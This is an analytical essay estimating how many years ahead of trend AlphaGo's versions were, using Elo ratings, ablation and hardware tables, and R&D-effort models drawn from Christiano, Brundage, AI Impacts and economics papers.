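One way to measure AlphaGo's lead is to estimate when the old trend would have produced a program as strong as Lee Sedol. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that Crazy Stone beat a top professional in 2013 with a four-stone handicap, which computer-go.info treats as worth three and a half stones. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up in 2016 or early 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, so by this measure it was barely early. The gap was far larger in Elo, with Crazy Stone rated 1929 in 2015 and Lee around 3500 in Brundage's chart. At 200 points a year, a program would have needed nearly eight more years to catch him,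 until about 2023.

The same difference in skill is three or four handicap stones and nearly 1,600 Elo points, or about 450 points per stone, compared with DeepMind's conversion rate of 230. The rate is probably higher here because strong players make fewer mistakes, so a small advantage decides more of their games. Yudkowsky was right that handicap stones compress the top of the scale, and anyone who measures the jump with them will find almost nothing. This also helps explain why Yamashita and Coulom reached such different estimates from similar programs. Yamashita's estimate of four years fits the handicap stones, and Coulom's estimate of ten fits the Elo ratings.

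Yudkowsky also doubted that programs had reached 5 dan, and asked whether the claim depended on special conditions such as fast games. It partly did. According to Wikipedia, Zen reached 5 dan in 2011 in games with 15 seconds a move, on a 26-core cluster. Programs usually do better against people when both have little time. But even if Zen was weaker than its rank at normal speed, the Elo calculation changes little, because Crazy Stone's rating comes from DeepMind's tournament, not KGS.

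His worry about hindsight applies to Elo as well. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) shows that the same progress in computer chess looks linear on the Elo scale and exponential on a rescaled version of it. On a scale that rises tenfold for every 400 Elo points, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui scores about a thousand times as high as Crazy Stone. If we extend the last year of ordinary progress in a straight line, the jump equals about 1,600 years of progress. Nobody would take that figure seriously, because earlier progress did not follow a straight line on that scale. The best defence of Elo is that ratings in chess, where the records are good, rose by a fairly steady 50 points a year for decades before anyone argued about AlphaGo.

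### The calculation with other choices

The table repeats the Elo calculation with different assumptions and gives the results in years ahead of the trend, with no deduction for hardware or self-play. It uses DeepMind's ratings throughout: 1929 for Crazy Stone, 3144 for the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, 3739 for the one that beat Lee Sedol, and 5185 for AlphaGo Zero. The last three ratings come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

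| Date given to Crazy Stone's rating | Earlier progress, Elo points a year | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, as Christiano had it | 200, Christiano's estimate | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 2015 | 200, Christiano's estimate | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 2015 | 230, one stone a year at DeepMind's conversion | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 2015 | 150, one stone a year at the rate among older programs | 8 | 12 | 20 |
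| 2015 | 307, Zen's pace on KGS from 2009 to 2012 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 2015 | 77, the pace on KGS from 2012 to 2015 | 16 | 23 | 40 |

The rate of 150 points per rank comes from DeepMind's tournament, where GnuGo, an old program with a KGS rank of 5 kyu, had a rating of 431. Crazy Stone was ten ranks higher and had 1,498 more points, so one rank was worth about 150 points among the programs whose progress makes up the trend. That is much less than the 230 that DeepMind took from KGS. Neither conversion is clearly right. The KGS ranks are the highest each program reached, and Silver and colleagues caution that the version on the server may have differed from the one they tested.

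The assumed rate of earlier progress has by far the largest effect. Treating the slow years from 2012 to 2015 as the trend makes the jump four times as large as using the fast years just before them. I would give the last row little weight, because it depends on a change of one rank over three years, and ranks are whole numbers. The slow period was also ending. Brundage reports that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, apparently thanks to neural networks, and that Facebook's darkforest had gained two or three ranks in a few months. Taking the 7-dan Zen as the previous record would take about a year off the jump to the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol.

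The choice of AlphaGo version as the end point matters nearly as much. If Crazy Stone's rating is dated to 2015 and earlier progress is taken to be 200 points a year, the jump is 6 years for the first AlphaGo and 14 years for AlphaGo Zero. Correcting Christiano's starting date, by comparison, adds three years to each result.

The ratings become less reliable towards the top. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2017 that AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high" if they came only from games between its own versions, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. This works well for the version that beat Lee. A 4–1 win corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, and adding that to Lee's rating of around 3500 gives almost exactly the published 3739, although five games leave a wide margin of error.

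Later versions have no such check. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against top professionals and lost none, which shows it was much stronger than they were but not by how much. Its lead of 1,119 points over the version that beat Lee depends on games between DeepMind's own programs. *truth from zero* (2017) notes that AlphaGo Zero's rating is over 1,500 points higher than the best human's, and no match against a person could confirm a difference that large.

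Measuring the jump in software alone requires removing the effect of hardware from both AlphaGo's gain and the earlier trend. The AlphaGo that played Fan Hui on many machines was rated 250 points above the single-machine version. That is about one year of progress, which agrees with the one stone that Christiano allowed for hardware. But Grace attributes about half of the earlier trend to faster computers. Removing hardware therefore reduces both AlphaGo's gain and the yearly progress it is divided by, so the jump in years could come out longer.

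The version that beat Lee Sedol is probably the best to measure, since it was the first to defeat one of the world's top players and its rating has some support from outside DeepMind. At a long-run rate of 150 to 230 points a year, it was seven to twelve years ahead of the trend, or six to eleven after subtracting a year for hardware. Christiano's final guess of ten years is within that range. His earlier guess of a "few years" is reasonable for the program that beat Fan Hui, but too low for the version DeepMind had five months later.

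### Has anyone measured the jump since?

The calculation follows AI Impacts' method for measuring jumps, and the group wanted somebody to do this for Go. In its list *Promising research projects* (2018), AI Impacts called recent Go AI "a particularly important one" among the technologies to check, and asked for the jump in Elo after adjusting for hardware. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a response to one of the listed projects, quotes this entry but measures ships and journeys around the world.

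No one seems to have published such a measurement for Go. AI Impacts (2020) lists that year's case studies, which include bridges, book production, superconductors and image recognition. Grace returned to Go in 2020 to examine how long programs took to pass through the human range. Grace found that they took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman level, but did not estimate the size of any jump.

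AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used ratings that the Swedish Chess Computer Association had published since 1984, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress up to 2018. Christiano remarked that nobody keeps such detailed records for Go.

If AI Impacts' method were applied strictly, AlphaGo might not make its list of jumps of ten years or more either. The method compares each record with the one before it, and DeepMind went from Crazy Stone's level to AlphaGo Zero's in four steps. At 200 points a year, the first AlphaGo was about six years ahead of the trend. The version that beat Lee added two and a half years, Master added about five, and AlphaGo Zero added one. Because AI Impacts starts a new, steeper trend after two surprising records in a row, it would probably describe Go as a jump of about six years followed by a change of slope. If DeepMind had worked in secret until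 October 2017 and then released only AlphaGo Zero, the same research would have produced a single jump of fourteen years.

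## Was the jump due to people, computing power or new ideas?

Christiano attributed the jump to DeepMind's investment, while Yudkowsky pointed out how little in AlphaGo was new. DeepMind's papers allow a partial test, because they report the program's ratings with parts switched off and on smaller machines. The contribution of people is the hardest to measure, because nobody can repeat the 2015 work under the same conditions with a smaller team.

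### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which Coulom had used in Crazy Stone since 2006. In their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues describe three stages of training:

1. A policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from about 30 million positions on KGS. In positions it had not seen before, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time.
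2. A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, and the training made its winning moves more likely. This copy then won over 80% of its games against the original.
3. The improved copy played 30 million games against itself, and a value network learned from them to estimate which side would win from a given position.

DeepMind used only one position from each of these games because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. An earlier value network, trained on complete human games, had memorised the results, and its error on new games was almost twice its error on the training games.

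During a match, AlphaGo repeated four steps until its time for the move ran out:

1. It followed the most promising moves through the continuations it had already explored until it reached a new position.
2. The policy network gave probabilities to the moves available there.
3. The value network estimated who would win. Separately, a much cruder and faster policy played the game out to the end, which is called a rollout. AlphaGo gave the two results equal weight.
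4. The program added this evaluation to the running average of every move on the way to the position.

The most promising move in the first step was the one with the highest score:

score = average result so far + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. Suppose P is 40% for one move and 5% for another. Before AlphaGo tries either, the first move's bonus is eight times the second's. The bonuses become equal only after AlphaGo has visited the first move seven times without trying the second. The search therefore spends most of its time on moves a strong human might play, but turns to others if those do badly. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most often.

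The network that imitated people guided the search better than its stronger copy did. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because people consider a wider range of good moves, whereas the copy had learned to focus on a single best one.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

AlphaGo Zero used no human games and no rollouts. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and its only inputs were the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. DeepMind still supplied the rules and designed the system to use the board's grid structure and symmetry.

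AlphaGo Zero started training from random play. Its network guided a tree search, which usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to predict both the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger. After 36 hours, according to the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 TPUs while the older version used 48.

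Brundage had wondered how much AlphaGo owed to its large collection of human games. The later versions seem to have owed very little to such games. DeepMind trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

Much of the improvement came from the network's design. When DeepMind trained the old and new designs on the same games, residual networks added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. At the old rate of about 200 points a year, each change equaled about three years of progress in Go. Researchers had developed residual networks for image recognition, at no cost to the Go field, so even a precise record of spending on Go would not have helped anyone predict them.

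### What was each part worth?

For the 2016 paper, DeepMind removed parts of the single-machine AlphaGo and measured the strength of what remained.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo on one machine | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without rollouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1929 |
| Policy network alone, with no search | 1517 |
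| Search and rollouts, with neither network | 1457 |

Without its networks, AlphaGo was over 470 points weaker than Crazy Stone, so DeepMind had not simply written a better program of the old kind. The two networks together added 1,433 points. When the policy network was added first, it contributed 959 points and the value network then contributed 474. In the opposite order, the value network contributed 620 and the policy network 813.

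The policy network was therefore more valuable than the value network, but less original, because other groups had built similar ones. SmartGo, a site for Go software, listed the value network among AlphaGo's new ideas, along with the way the program combined a fast search with slow networks. But programmers had already used neural networks to judge positions, with great success in backgammon and little in Go. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported that many researchers had concluded no program could learn a function for judging Go positions. DeepMind made the old idea work by using a deeper network and far more games, which fits Yudkowsky's description of AlphaGo as mostly existing technology.

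Without search, AlphaGo's policy network played at the level of Pachi and Fuego, but Crazy Stone was rated about 410 points higher and won 92% of its games against the network. The statement in the 2016 paper's abstract that the networks alone play at the level of state-of-the-art tree-search programs is therefore only partly true. Brundage went further and wrote that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed every existing program that used it, which the ratings contradict. The version of AlphaGo without rollouts did outperform them all, but it still used tree search.

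### How much came from hardware?

DeepMind also ran the complete program on machines of different sizes.

| Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 2181 |
| 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 2738 |
| 48 CPUs, 4 GPUs | 2850 |
| 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3140 |
| 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | 3168 |

The version with 176 GPUs, which played Fan Hui, won 77% of its games against the single machine with eight. Turning the Elo formula round converts this into points:

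lead = 400 × log₁₀(0.77 / 0.23) ≈ 210

The 95% confidence interval for the win rate is 70% to 82%, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 150 to 260 points. The 250-point difference in the ratings, equal to about a year of progress on the old trend, falls within that range. DeepMind needed 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs to gain that much.

The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 1,211 points stronger than Crazy Stone. If we start with a conventional search and add the policy network, then the value network and finally the extra machines, the gains are 487, 474 and 250 points. Added in this order, hardware accounts for about a fifth of the total.

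Brundage read the same data differently, pointing out that the version with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than the newest experimental Zen. If we start from that version, the new methods account for 252 points and additional hardware for 959, or nearly four-fifths. Hardware's share depends on whether we count the methods or the hardware first, because AlphaGo's networks need GPUs to run at a useful speed, while Crazy Stone could not use GPUs at all.

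Brundage's version of the calculation overstates the contribution of hardware. A lead of 252 points is more than one amateur rank and means winning 81% of games. One GPU is also an unusually bad setup, because it had to run both networks for 40 search threads. Adding a second GPU gained 557 points, while the next six together gained only 152. With two GPUs and 48 CPUs, AlphaGo was 809 points above Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 CPUs. A university group could have afforded that machine for a match, though not the computing that DeepMind used to develop the program.

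More broadly, Brundage proposed keeping separate records for small and large budgets. Crazy Stone held the record for one or two people with modest computers. AlphaGo set the record for more than a dozen leading researchers with massive computing power, a category in which nobody had competed before. On this view, a direct comparison of the two programs mixes progress in Go with the arrival of a new kind of competitor. Brundage also wanted to adjust for data and expertise, since people like Silver and Huang had years of experience with the game. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing program for Atari video games to Go unchanged.

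Separate records for small and large budgets would be useful for forecasting, but AlphaGo would have been just as sudden for its opponents. Work done on a large budget can also raise the small-budget record. That record had risen a lot by 2019, when Wu trained KataGo on fewer than 30 GPUs using methods that DeepMind had found on a large budget.

### Training compute can replace search compute

The GPU tests cover only search compute, the computing power AlphaGo used to choose each move. They don't show what would have happened if DeepMind had used less compute for training. The best measurements of the effect of training compute come from a simpler game.

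Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-type networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones varied the size of the networks and the length of training, saved 2,800 snapshots and rated them by playing them against one another. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours.

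Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute raised the best rating by about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. Christiano had told Jones about a toy model with the same odds, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins.

Jones also found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. Search has to be repeated for every move, so it may take more computation than it seems to. Jones's explanation for the ratio is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

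AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example of this substitution in Go. Its network was rated 3055 without search, within 90 points of the program that had needed 176 GPUs to beat Fan Hui. At Jones's rates for Hex, the extra machines in that match, which allowed 22 times as much search, should have added about 570 points, more than twice what DeepMind got. Part of the shortfall may come from spreading one search over many machines.

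Jones looked for sudden improvements as compute increased, which might have meant that a network had discovered a key insight, but performance rose smoothly on every board. Jones warned that this could be peculiar to Hex, but *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similarly regular gains in Connect Four and Pentago. If Go behaves the same way, more computing power causes a sudden jump only when someone adds a lot of it at once.

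### The method arrived at the same time as the laboratory

The jump is hard to credit to DeepMind's size alone, because researchers elsewhere began applying deep neural networks to Go at about the same time as DeepMind. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, December 2014) described a network that predicted expert moves 44% of the time and consistently beat the old program GnuGo. Clark and Storkey worked at the University of Edinburgh, without the backing of a large laboratory.

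The same month, Maddison and colleagues reported predicting 55% of expert moves correctly. Their twelve-layer network beat GnuGo in 97% of games, compared with 3% for their smallest three-layer network. Sutskever, a co-author, had tried a network with one hidden layer in 2008, but it could not play Go at a reasonable level. The main differences by 2014 were depth, size and the computing power to train such networks. The gain came partly from hardware, but image recognition research had already demonstrated the approach, and anyone with a few GPUs could use it.

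Facebook's darkforest is the best available comparison for AlphaGo, because Tian and Zhu used the same basic method with a much smaller team. If playing strength in Go rose with training compute at the rate Jones found for Hex, DeepMind's 25-fold advantage in training compute would add about 700 Elo points. But the Hex networks generated their own training games, whereas extra GPUs cannot produce more human games to learn from. Facebook's policy network predicted 57.1% of human moves on its own test games, almost the same as DeepMind's 57.0%.

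The two networks also played at a similar level without search. Against Pachi with 100,000 simulations a move, Facebook's best network won 73% of games, and the version of DeepMind's network trained by self-play won 85%. Maddison and colleagues' network had won 11% against the same kind of opponent. In about a year, two people at Facebook had made most of the progress that DeepMind had made on the policy network.

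Facebook's Go program did not have a value network, but probably not because Facebook lacked computing power. At 3 milliseconds a move and 150 moves a game, a single GPU could play DeepMind's 30 million training games in about 156 days. Training the value network took another 350 GPU-days. The 64 GPUs Facebook used for one tournament could have done both jobs in a week or two if they were comparable to DeepMind's.

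That estimate covers only the run that worked. A large laboratory also uses computing power on experiments to decide which run to make. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind chose the program's settings, such as the balance between the value network and rollouts. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 400 GPUs about eight days, or around 3,300 GPU-days, more than twice the GPU time used to train AlphaGo's networks. DeepMind switched to a method that uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next, and needed only 50 games per test instead of 1,000.

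The clearest evidence of the value of DeepMind's people is the version of AlphaGo without a value network. Like darkforest, it combined a policy network with rollouts and tree search. On eight GPUs it was 487 points stronger than Crazy Stone. Darkforest, on 44 GPUs, reached 5 dan on KGS, one rank below the best that Crazy Stone and Zen had achieved there. DeepMind's program was therefore at least two amateur ranks stronger than darkforest with similar networks and less hardware, though its result came from a private tournament and darkforest's from an online server.

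The details of the search probably explain much of this difference. Darkforest used its network to pick the top three or five moves and then ignored the probabilities the network had given them, while AlphaGo used its network's probabilities throughout the search. Tian and Zhu also tried fast rollouts like DeepMind's. Their version predicted human moves slightly better, but the program played worse with it than with Pachi's handwritten rules. Such problems take time and experience to solve, and eight of AlphaGo's authors worked on its search.

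### What would have happened without DeepMind?

Go programs would probably have improved quickly in 2015 and 2016 even without DeepMind. Zen and darkforest were already gaining ranks with neural networks, and *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* records that darkforest came second in the 2016 UEC Cup. These programs are imperfect evidence of progress without DeepMind, because Tian and Zhu, who developed darkforest, built on the work of Maddison and colleagues, and three of those four authors worked for Google. But the Edinburgh network would have existed without DeepMind.

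Without its value network, AlphaGo was rated 2416. If another team had reached that level by late 2015 and then gained 200 points a year, it would have caught up with Lee Sedol, at about 3500, around 2021. The older methods alone would have got there around 2023. Somebody would probably have built a good value network before 2021, since Tian and Zhu mention training a second network to evaluate the board as a possible next step. Their final draft came after the AlphaGo paper, though, so the idea may not have been independent. A reasonable guess is that DeepMind brought superhuman Go forward by two to five years.

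Another large company might have done the same thing a little later. Brundage suggested that a delay could have made the jump bigger. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, he argued, faster hardware might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman strength in a single step.

### Was progress gradual inside DeepMind?

Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the questions of whether there was a jump within DeepMind and how good its second-best attempt was. The public record of Go programs is not enough to answer either question. If DeepMind's own progress was gradual, the jump looked sudden partly because of when it chose to publish.

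According to the American Go E-Journal (2016), AlphaGo began in 2014 as a project of just Huang and Silver. The first program with published results appears in Maddison and colleagues' paper. Its network scored 11% against Pachi, which implies a rating about 360 points below Pachi's, and adding tree search gained roughly 325 points. Pachi was rated 1298 in DeepMind's later tournament, but it ran four times as many simulations there. The 2014 program's rating was therefore about 1260 or lower, although chaining results together like this gives only a very rough estimate.

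| Version | Date | Elo rating | Hardware during play | Average gain since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network with search | December 2014 | about 1260 at most | 1 GPU | – |
| Beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3144 | 176 GPUs | about 190 a month |
| Beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3739 | 48 TPUs | about 120 a month |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4858 | 4 TPUs | about 110 a month |
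| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5185 | 4 TPUs | about 35 a month |

The final rate may be too low, since AlphaGo Zero could have been finished well before its publication. Even so, DeepMind's program improved about as much in one or two months of 2015 or 2016 as the whole field had in a typical year. These figures look more like rapid improvement over time than a single jump. They also make it unlikely that more powerful match hardware drove the later gains. Okun, reporting on a talk Silver gave in Wuzhen in 2017, wrote that Master used a tenth of the computation of the version that beat Lee.

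Five versions in nearly three years are too few to show whether there were leaps in between. Chen and colleagues describe some of what happened between versions. They adjusted the search settings after each new version, and twice before the Lee Sedol match this added about 100 points, or half a year of progress at the old rate. With a better schedule for using its clock time, the program won 66.5% of games against a version with a fixed time per move, a gain of about 120 points. Each team passed its settings to the next, so the gains accumulated. The fast players that produced training games improved by 129 to 300 points in each of four rounds.

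Other steps were much larger. The move to TPUs brought a large gain, which Chen and colleagues do not quantify, and the new network designs in Master and AlphaGo Zero each added about 600 points. These numbers come from games between DeepMind's own programs, so they are probably inflated. Still, progress inside the laboratory seems to have combined frequent small gains with a few changes that equalled years of progress at the old rate. DeepMind has not published its failed designs, so the strength of its second-best attempt is unknown.

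On a shorter timescale, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose steadily from random play during training, without the collapses that earlier research had led people to expect. But it took only a day and a half to surpass the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, so someone who checked on the project once a week could have missed the entire rise.

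## Can the size of a jump be predicted from the rise in effort?

If DeepMind's spending caused the jump in Go, someone who knew about the spending in advance should have been able to estimate the jump. Christiano thought so, and wrote in the 2021 chat that the key input would be "the precise form of the dependence on R&D spending" as Go moved from a single programmer to a large team. He added that most reasonable forms would be roughly right, but didn't choose one. The simplest form is easy to write down, but using it requires two numbers that nobody recorded for Go.

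### What is a tenfold rise in effort worth?

Suppose that performance rises with the logarithm of accumulated effort, meaning all the effort that people have ever put into a task:

performance = a × ln(accumulated effort) + constant

Every doubling of the total then brings the same gain, whether it goes from one person-year to two or from a thousand to two thousand. If accumulated effort grows by a factor G each year, performance rises by a × ln G a year. Multiplying accumulated effort by k adds a × ln k. Dividing the gain by the yearly rate removes the constant a:

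years of progress = ln k / ln G

As an illustration, here is the value of a tenfold rise (k = 10) in three imaginary fields:

| Growth of accumulated effort before the rise | G | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1.1 | 24 |
| 40% a year | 1.4 | 7 |
| Fourfold each year | 4 | 1.7 |

The same surge in effort causes a large jump in a neglected field but a small one in a field that is already growing fast. A field that quadruples its effort every year would reach ten times its present total in under two years anyway, so a large laboratory that brings a tenfold increase at once saves it less than two years.

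### Money buys a faster rate

The formula unrealistically treats the tenfold rise as instant. A company can hire twenty people tomorrow, but it can't buy past work on a problem that nobody has worked on. Spending more raises the effort per year, but total effort still takes time to accumulate.

A second illustration shows how much this matters. A field has an accumulated effort of 1 and adds 0.2 a year. Both numbers have been growing steadily at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Then a large laboratory arrives and raises yearly effort from 0.2 to 2. After two years the total has gone from 1 to 5:

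ln 5 / 0.2 ≈ 8 years of old progress in 2 years

The field is now six years ahead of its trend. The instant version of the formula would have given 11.5 years.

The lead then depends on the laboratory's budget. If its effort also grows by 20% a year, the lead keeps rising towards 11.5 years, and progress settles back to the old pace at a higher level. If its effort stays at 2, the lead grows for four and a half years, peaks at seven years, and then shrinks, because the same yearly effort adds a smaller and smaller share to the total. Either way, the field progresses unusually fast for a while. The pace is ten times the old one on the laboratory's first day and twice the old one by the end of the second year.

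This example produces a jump only if the laboratory keeps its results private. If it publishes every few months, outsiders see the record start to rise more steeply, whereas after two years without publishing they see one new record, six years early. DeepMind was closer to the second case, because outsiders saw nothing stronger from the company between its paper on move prediction in December 2014 and the AlphaGo paper in 2016.

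### Does research follow this pattern?

Economists use a closely related equation to describe technological progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is current research effort, and θ is a constant. β describes how much harder progress becomes as technology improves. λ describes how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace; if it is lower, the pace less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

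When λ is 1, the equation implies that A^β rises in proportion to accumulated effort. Once the starting level is negligible, the logarithm of A therefore rises with the logarithm of accumulated effort, which is the form used above. Elo ratings fit this quite well because they are roughly logarithmic. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues treat a gain of about 100 Elo points as equivalent to halving the computing power needed to play at a given level.

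The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* divides the growth rate of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it, and calls the result research productivity. This fell in almost every case examined, which means that sustaining exponential growth at a constant rate takes more and more researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate.

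The logarithmic form predicts roughly this, since a fixed team adds a smaller and smaller proportion to the total. Exceptions include cotton, where research productivity rose on one of two measures, and two categories of cancer research, where it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find at first and harder later. If so, a young field could respond to new money more strongly than the formula predicts.

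Estimates of β range from 0.2 for computer chips to 7.2 for one measure of corn yields. This variation has little effect on the size of a jump measured in years. A high β reduces the gain from extra effort, but it also means that past progress was slow, and the two effects cancel. For a given rise in effort, the jump therefore depends mainly on how fast effort was already growing. In chip research it grew by about 6.8% a year, so a lasting tenfold rise would eventually have produced ln 10 / 0.068, or about 34 years of progress.

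This result is a problem for Christiano's premise about crowded fields, because chip research was already large and well funded, and the formula does not imply that a tenfold rise in effort would achieve little there. Crowded fields are protected from sudden jumps mainly because no newcomer can multiply the field's total effort by ten. Rapid growth in effort also protects them, but a field can be crowded without growing quickly.

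*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same kind of equation to AI systems that do research, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. It estimates that a decade of rapid growth in AI research effort would produce as much progress as more than 300 years at the ordinary pace. The estimate is so high partly because ordinary research effort grows by only about 4% a year, which puts the world economy near the neglected end of the scale.

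### How strong is the evidence that effort matters?

The data from Bloom and colleagues are weaker evidence than they appear. Erdil and colleagues re-examined the figures for the US economy and found that research effort and productivity had risen almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes it very hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. For that purpose, 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that the measured effort had no influence on progress (p = 0.13).

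Stockfish, an open-source program with a public record of its strength, provides better evidence. Its developers try out proposed changes on a shared testing system. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day and had 255 observations of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024. They estimated β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39, and this time effort had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004). They still call the evidence weaker than they would like, partly because causation may also run the other way, with developers running more tests when they expect progress.

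With λ at 0.39, ten times as much effort makes progress only about 2.5 times as fast. In the second illustration, two years of the laboratory's work would then bring four years of progress at the old rate instead of eight, and the lead would be two years instead of six. The eventual lead would still be 11.5 years if effort kept growing, but the field would take much longer to reach it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a form in which the growth rate of technology rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers and ideas never get harder to find. Going from 10 researchers to 100 would then double the pace, which also gives a lead of two years after two years, but this lead would never stop growing. Christiano's remark that most reasonable forms would be roughly right is therefore only partly correct. A surge in effort puts a field ahead of its trend under all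 three forms, but the size of the lead after two years varies by a factor of three.

Much of the recent research concentrates on a different quantity, the ratio λ/β, usually written r. It gives the percentage by which technology eventually grows for each 1% growth in effort. Published estimates for software vary a lot:

| Field | Estimate of r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.8 | Erdil and colleagues |
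| Linear programming | 1.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 | Erdil and colleagues |

Except for Stockfish, each estimate is based on a single average rate of progress and a count of people who published on the subject. The 90% interval for linear programming runs from 0.2 to 3.1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for AI research, from work by Ho and Whitfill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the comparable return for AI model efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

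Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal if AI systems take over AI research, because it helps determine whether progress would keep accelerating. But r cancels out of the formula for a jump, just as β does. To predict how many years a surge is worth, a forecaster needs the size of the surge, the past growth of effort, and λ, none of which can be worked out from r.

### Applying the formula to Go

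Nobody kept a record of spending on computer Go, so k and G have to be guesses.

If effort is measured by team size, k is about 10 to 20 when DeepMind's team is compared with a typical rival's. That may be too high, because DeepMind's team should arguably be compared with everyone who was working on Go. If the rest of the field amounted to ten full-time people, a DeepMind team of 20 raised the total from 10 to 30, and k is only 3. If effort is measured by computing power instead, k could be 50, based on Brundage's comparison of CPUs.

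G also depends on what counts as effort. After ten years of steady work, another year adds a tenth to a field's accumulated effort, so G is 1.1. Go in 2014 was close to this if the count starts with Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. If effort means computing power, chip density doubling every two years suggests a G of about 1.4. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures of effort can grow much faster in a new field, because they start from almost nothing. Someone who counted only work on deep neural networks for Go might choose a G of 2 or more.

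The table assumes that DeepMind multiplied yearly effort by k for two years, from early 2014 to the match against Lee Sedol, and that λ is 1. The number of years ahead of the trend is then

ln(1 + 2k × ln G) / ln G − 2

| Yearly effort multiplied by | G = 1.1 | G = 1.4 | G = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | under 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| 50 | 23 | 9 | 4 |

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was about seven to twelve years ahead of the trend. Two plausible combinations give nine years: a tenfold rise in people in a field growing by 10% a year, and a fiftyfold rise in computing power in a field growing by 40% a year. The 23 years in the bottom left corner should probably be ignored, because that combination includes computing power in the surge but not in the earlier growth.

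The rise in effort could account for the whole jump, as Christiano believed, but this is weak confirmation because someone who knew DeepMind's plans in 2014 could have used the same formula to defend any forecast from under one year to fourteen. It is easy to pick the row that matches the result afterwards.

If λ is lower, the rise in effort explains less of the jump. With the Stockfish estimate of 0.39, the two combinations that gave nine years give about 2.5 and 4 years instead. The full team also did not work for the whole two years. But the Stockfish estimate is for automated tests, and a well-run team of twenty may waste less work than those tests do. There is no estimate of λ for Go programmers.

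The formula fits progress inside DeepMind a little better. It implies that a team of fixed size should improve quickly at first and then slow down. DeepMind's monthly Elo gains did shrink between 2015 and 2017, though part of the early gain came from catching up with existing programs.

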